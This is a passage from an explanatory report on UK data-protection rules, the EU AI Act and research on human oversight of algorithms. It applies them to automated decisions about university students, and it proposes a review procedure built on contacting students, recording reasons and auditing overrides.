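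The ICO lists awarding grades among the decisions that may be significant. But another of its examples suggests that human involvement can count as "meaningful" without a review of the student's circumstances. In that example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, though nobody asks the employee why they were late.

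If software withdraws Student A automatically, the university must allow representations and a human review. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that the reviewer should consider any additional information or evidence that the person provides. But if an engagement officer looks at the attendance data and makes the decision, Student A has none of these rights and would have to rely on the university's own appeals procedure.

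The campaign group Open Rights Group pointed to this gap before the law passed. In *Briefing*, delli Santi (2025) recommended extending Article 22 rights to partly automated decisions. This would give universities more requests to handle, but those that already hear appeals might not have to change much.

Simple rules may create another gap. The ICO thinks software may not be making a decision if it only applies a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. A university could argue that the same is true of software that withdraws everyone below 50% attendance. That argument might fail, because withdrawing a student is much more serious than rejecting a card. If it succeeded, students would have fewer data protection rights under a crude rule than under a sophisticated model.

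The timetable is also slow for a student who is losing a place on a course. The university must respond to a challenge without undue delay and within a month, but can take up to two more months if the request is complex. By then, the student could have missed most of a term.

All this guidance could still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO had promised a final version for the summer of 2026 and that a statutory code isn't expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from November, still called the regulator's guidance on the subject "forthcoming".

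### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses in education covers deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people should be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the school or university to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them.

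These duties could prevent some bad decisions, but they are about supervising a system. An overseer could understand the software well, have the power to overrule it, and still never speak to Student A.

It is unclear whether the list covers a dropout-risk score. A supplier could argue that predicting whether a student will leave is different from evaluating what the student has learned. That argument is weaker if the score depends mainly on marks and the university uses it to decide what teaching the student gets. The Act doesn't cover a fixed attendance rule, because it doesn't apply to software that only carries out rules written by people.

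The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as those in education, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The table gives the most likely position for four kinds of decision. A British university dealing with its own students in Britain would normally need only the UK column.

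| Decision | Article 22 (EU) | UK rules | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risk score triggers a friendly email | Outside, as the effect is too small | Outside, for the same reason | Unclear |
| An officer reviews a risk score and withdraws a student | Outside, unless the officer relies heavily on the score | Outside, if the officer's involvement is meaningful | Unclear, but the officer's involvement doesn't exempt the system |
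| Software withdraws everyone below 50% attendance | Probably covered | Possibly outside, as a person set the rule | Outside |
| A trained model marks a final exam and nobody checks it | Covered | Covered | Covered, as a high-risk use |

### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they mostly depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do badly. The policies therefore offer little protection. They also help governments justify using flawed algorithms, because officials can point to the human supposedly in control and blame that person when something goes wrong.

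Suppose a university is considering software that would wrongly withdraw 40 students a year. Its governors would reject a fully automatic system, but they approve this one because staff will check every case. The reviewers see only the attendance data and correct 4 of the 40 mistakes. Every change they make is right, but the university wrongly withdraws 36 students whom it would have kept if nobody had offered to review the cases.

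The 2020 grades fit part of this argument. Teachers' judgements and signatures made the process seem to depend on people who knew the students, but in a large class the teachers couldn't change the number of As. In a draft impact assessment published in May 2026, the ICO also mentions evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

One reply is that Green's evidence is mainly about people correcting an algorithm's predictions. A reviewer who phones Student A is doing a different task, which is to learn about the parent's illness and judge whether a penalty is fair. The evidence on call workers in Allegheny County and on radiologists with clinical histories suggests that people can make good use of information a model lacks. Removing the reviewers from a system already in use would also leave Student A with nobody to tell about the illness.

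This reply is a convincing defence of asking students what happened, but it doesn't justify buying the software. Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions either. He wants government agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that any proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to have a say.

A university could apply a simple version of this test when deciding whether to use a score for penalties. It would assume that reviewers will correct none of the mistakes unless it has its own figures showing otherwise. In the example, the governors would have had to decide whether they could accept 40 wrongful withdrawals a year, without counting on reviews to reduce that number.

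In its draft advice, the ICO says that once a system is in use, organizations should monitor how often reviewers change a decision after a challenge, since frequent changes may mean that the system has a problem. Infrequent changes don't prove that the system works, because reviewers may be approving everything or students may not know that they can complain.

### A review procedure for Students A and B

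Suppose both students' attendance is below the required 80%, and they are due a formal warning, which could lead to withdrawal. The university could review their cases in five steps. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others, and none of it comes from a test of the whole procedure.

| Step | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the student before imposing a penalty | Proactive advising raised graduation at Georgia State, but not at the ten other universities in the trial | Some evidence that contact can help, none about penalties |
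| Give the reviewer a list of what the score leaves out | Reminders made no significant difference in the house-price experiment | Reasonable, but unproven |
| Ask an open question | No direct test | Only reasonable |
| Record a reason | People who have to answer for a decision seem less prone to automation bias | Indirect evidence from other fields |
| Compare overrides across groups | Overrides widened a racial gap in Kentucky and narrowed one in Allegheny County | Good evidence that differences arise, none that checking removes them |

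**Contact before penalty.** The university sends both students the same short message, saying it has noticed their absences and would like to talk before deciding anything. City, University of London takes a similar approach. Henry and Weiss Johnson describe its analytics as a starting point for conversations and say that staff shouldn't make decisions on the data alone. They also say City is still looking at how to measure the effect of its analytics.

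Student B replies the next day. Student A is at the hospital and answers only after a second message and a phone call. If a student never answers, the university could send the warning, but the Abrahart case showed that it shouldn't treat silence as proof that the student has no good reason.

Unless its caseloads are very low, a university can't do this for every student with a high risk score, but it only needs to do it for those who are due a warning. If 200 of 4,000 flagged students are due one, half an hour each comes to 100 hours, or about 17 hours for each of six engagement officers. The other 3,800 could get the usual email.

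Before the conversation, the reviewer reads a half-page list of what the score uses and what it leaves out. The score uses attendance, late assignments and the fall in marks, but not illness, disability, caring duties, bereavement, paid work or faults in the attendance system. The list should also include a short warning about double-counting. The ICO's draft advice is to tell people which factors contributed to an automated decision. Students might find it just as useful to know which factors could not have contributed.

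The reviewer asks both students an open question: "What has been happening since October?" A reviewer using a checklist might ask whether the student is ill, disabled or a carer, and Student A could honestly say no to all three, because not everyone who looks after a parent thinks of it as caring. An open question lets Student A describe the hospital visits without choosing a category.

Student B says the course seems pointless. The reviewer asks when this started and whether anything else has become less enjoyable, since a loss of interest can be a sign of depression. Student B says everything else is fine and a part-time programming job is much more interesting than the course. The answer may not be complete, but the reviewer has given Student B a fair chance to mention a problem.

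To change a decision, a human review needs a recorded reason. The reviewer cancels Student A's warning and writes: "Seriously ill parent since October. About 15 hours of care a week. Hospital letter seen. Will use recorded lectures on treatment days. Review on 1 March." The reviewer doesn't name the illness because a later reader doesn't need that detail. Student A's risk score stays at 68%.

Student B's warning goes ahead, with the note: "No circumstances reported after follow-up questions. Wants to change course. Meeting with the computing department arranged." If Student B later sees a doctor about depression, another reviewer can see what the university knew at the time and look at the case again.

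**A check of overrides across groups.** At the end of the year, an analyst compares how often reviewers cancelled warnings for different groups. The results could look like this:

| | Home students | International students |
|---|---|---|
| Due a warning | 100 | 100 |
| Spoke to a reviewer | 80 | 40 |
| Warning cancelled | 24 | 12 |

Reviewers cancelled 30% of the warnings among the students they spoke to, both home and international. They cancelled twice as many warnings for home students because they reached more of them, so training reviewers to be more even-handed would probably achieve little. The more obvious problem is that they never spoke to 60 of the international students, compared with 20 of the home students. If 30% of those students also had a good reason, the university has wrongly warned 18 international students and 6 home students. It could try phoning at different times,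 or ask the international societies why students don't reply.

The university couldn't make the same comparison for carers. It identifies most of them only when they speak to a reviewer, so the carers it fails to reach would be missing from the table.
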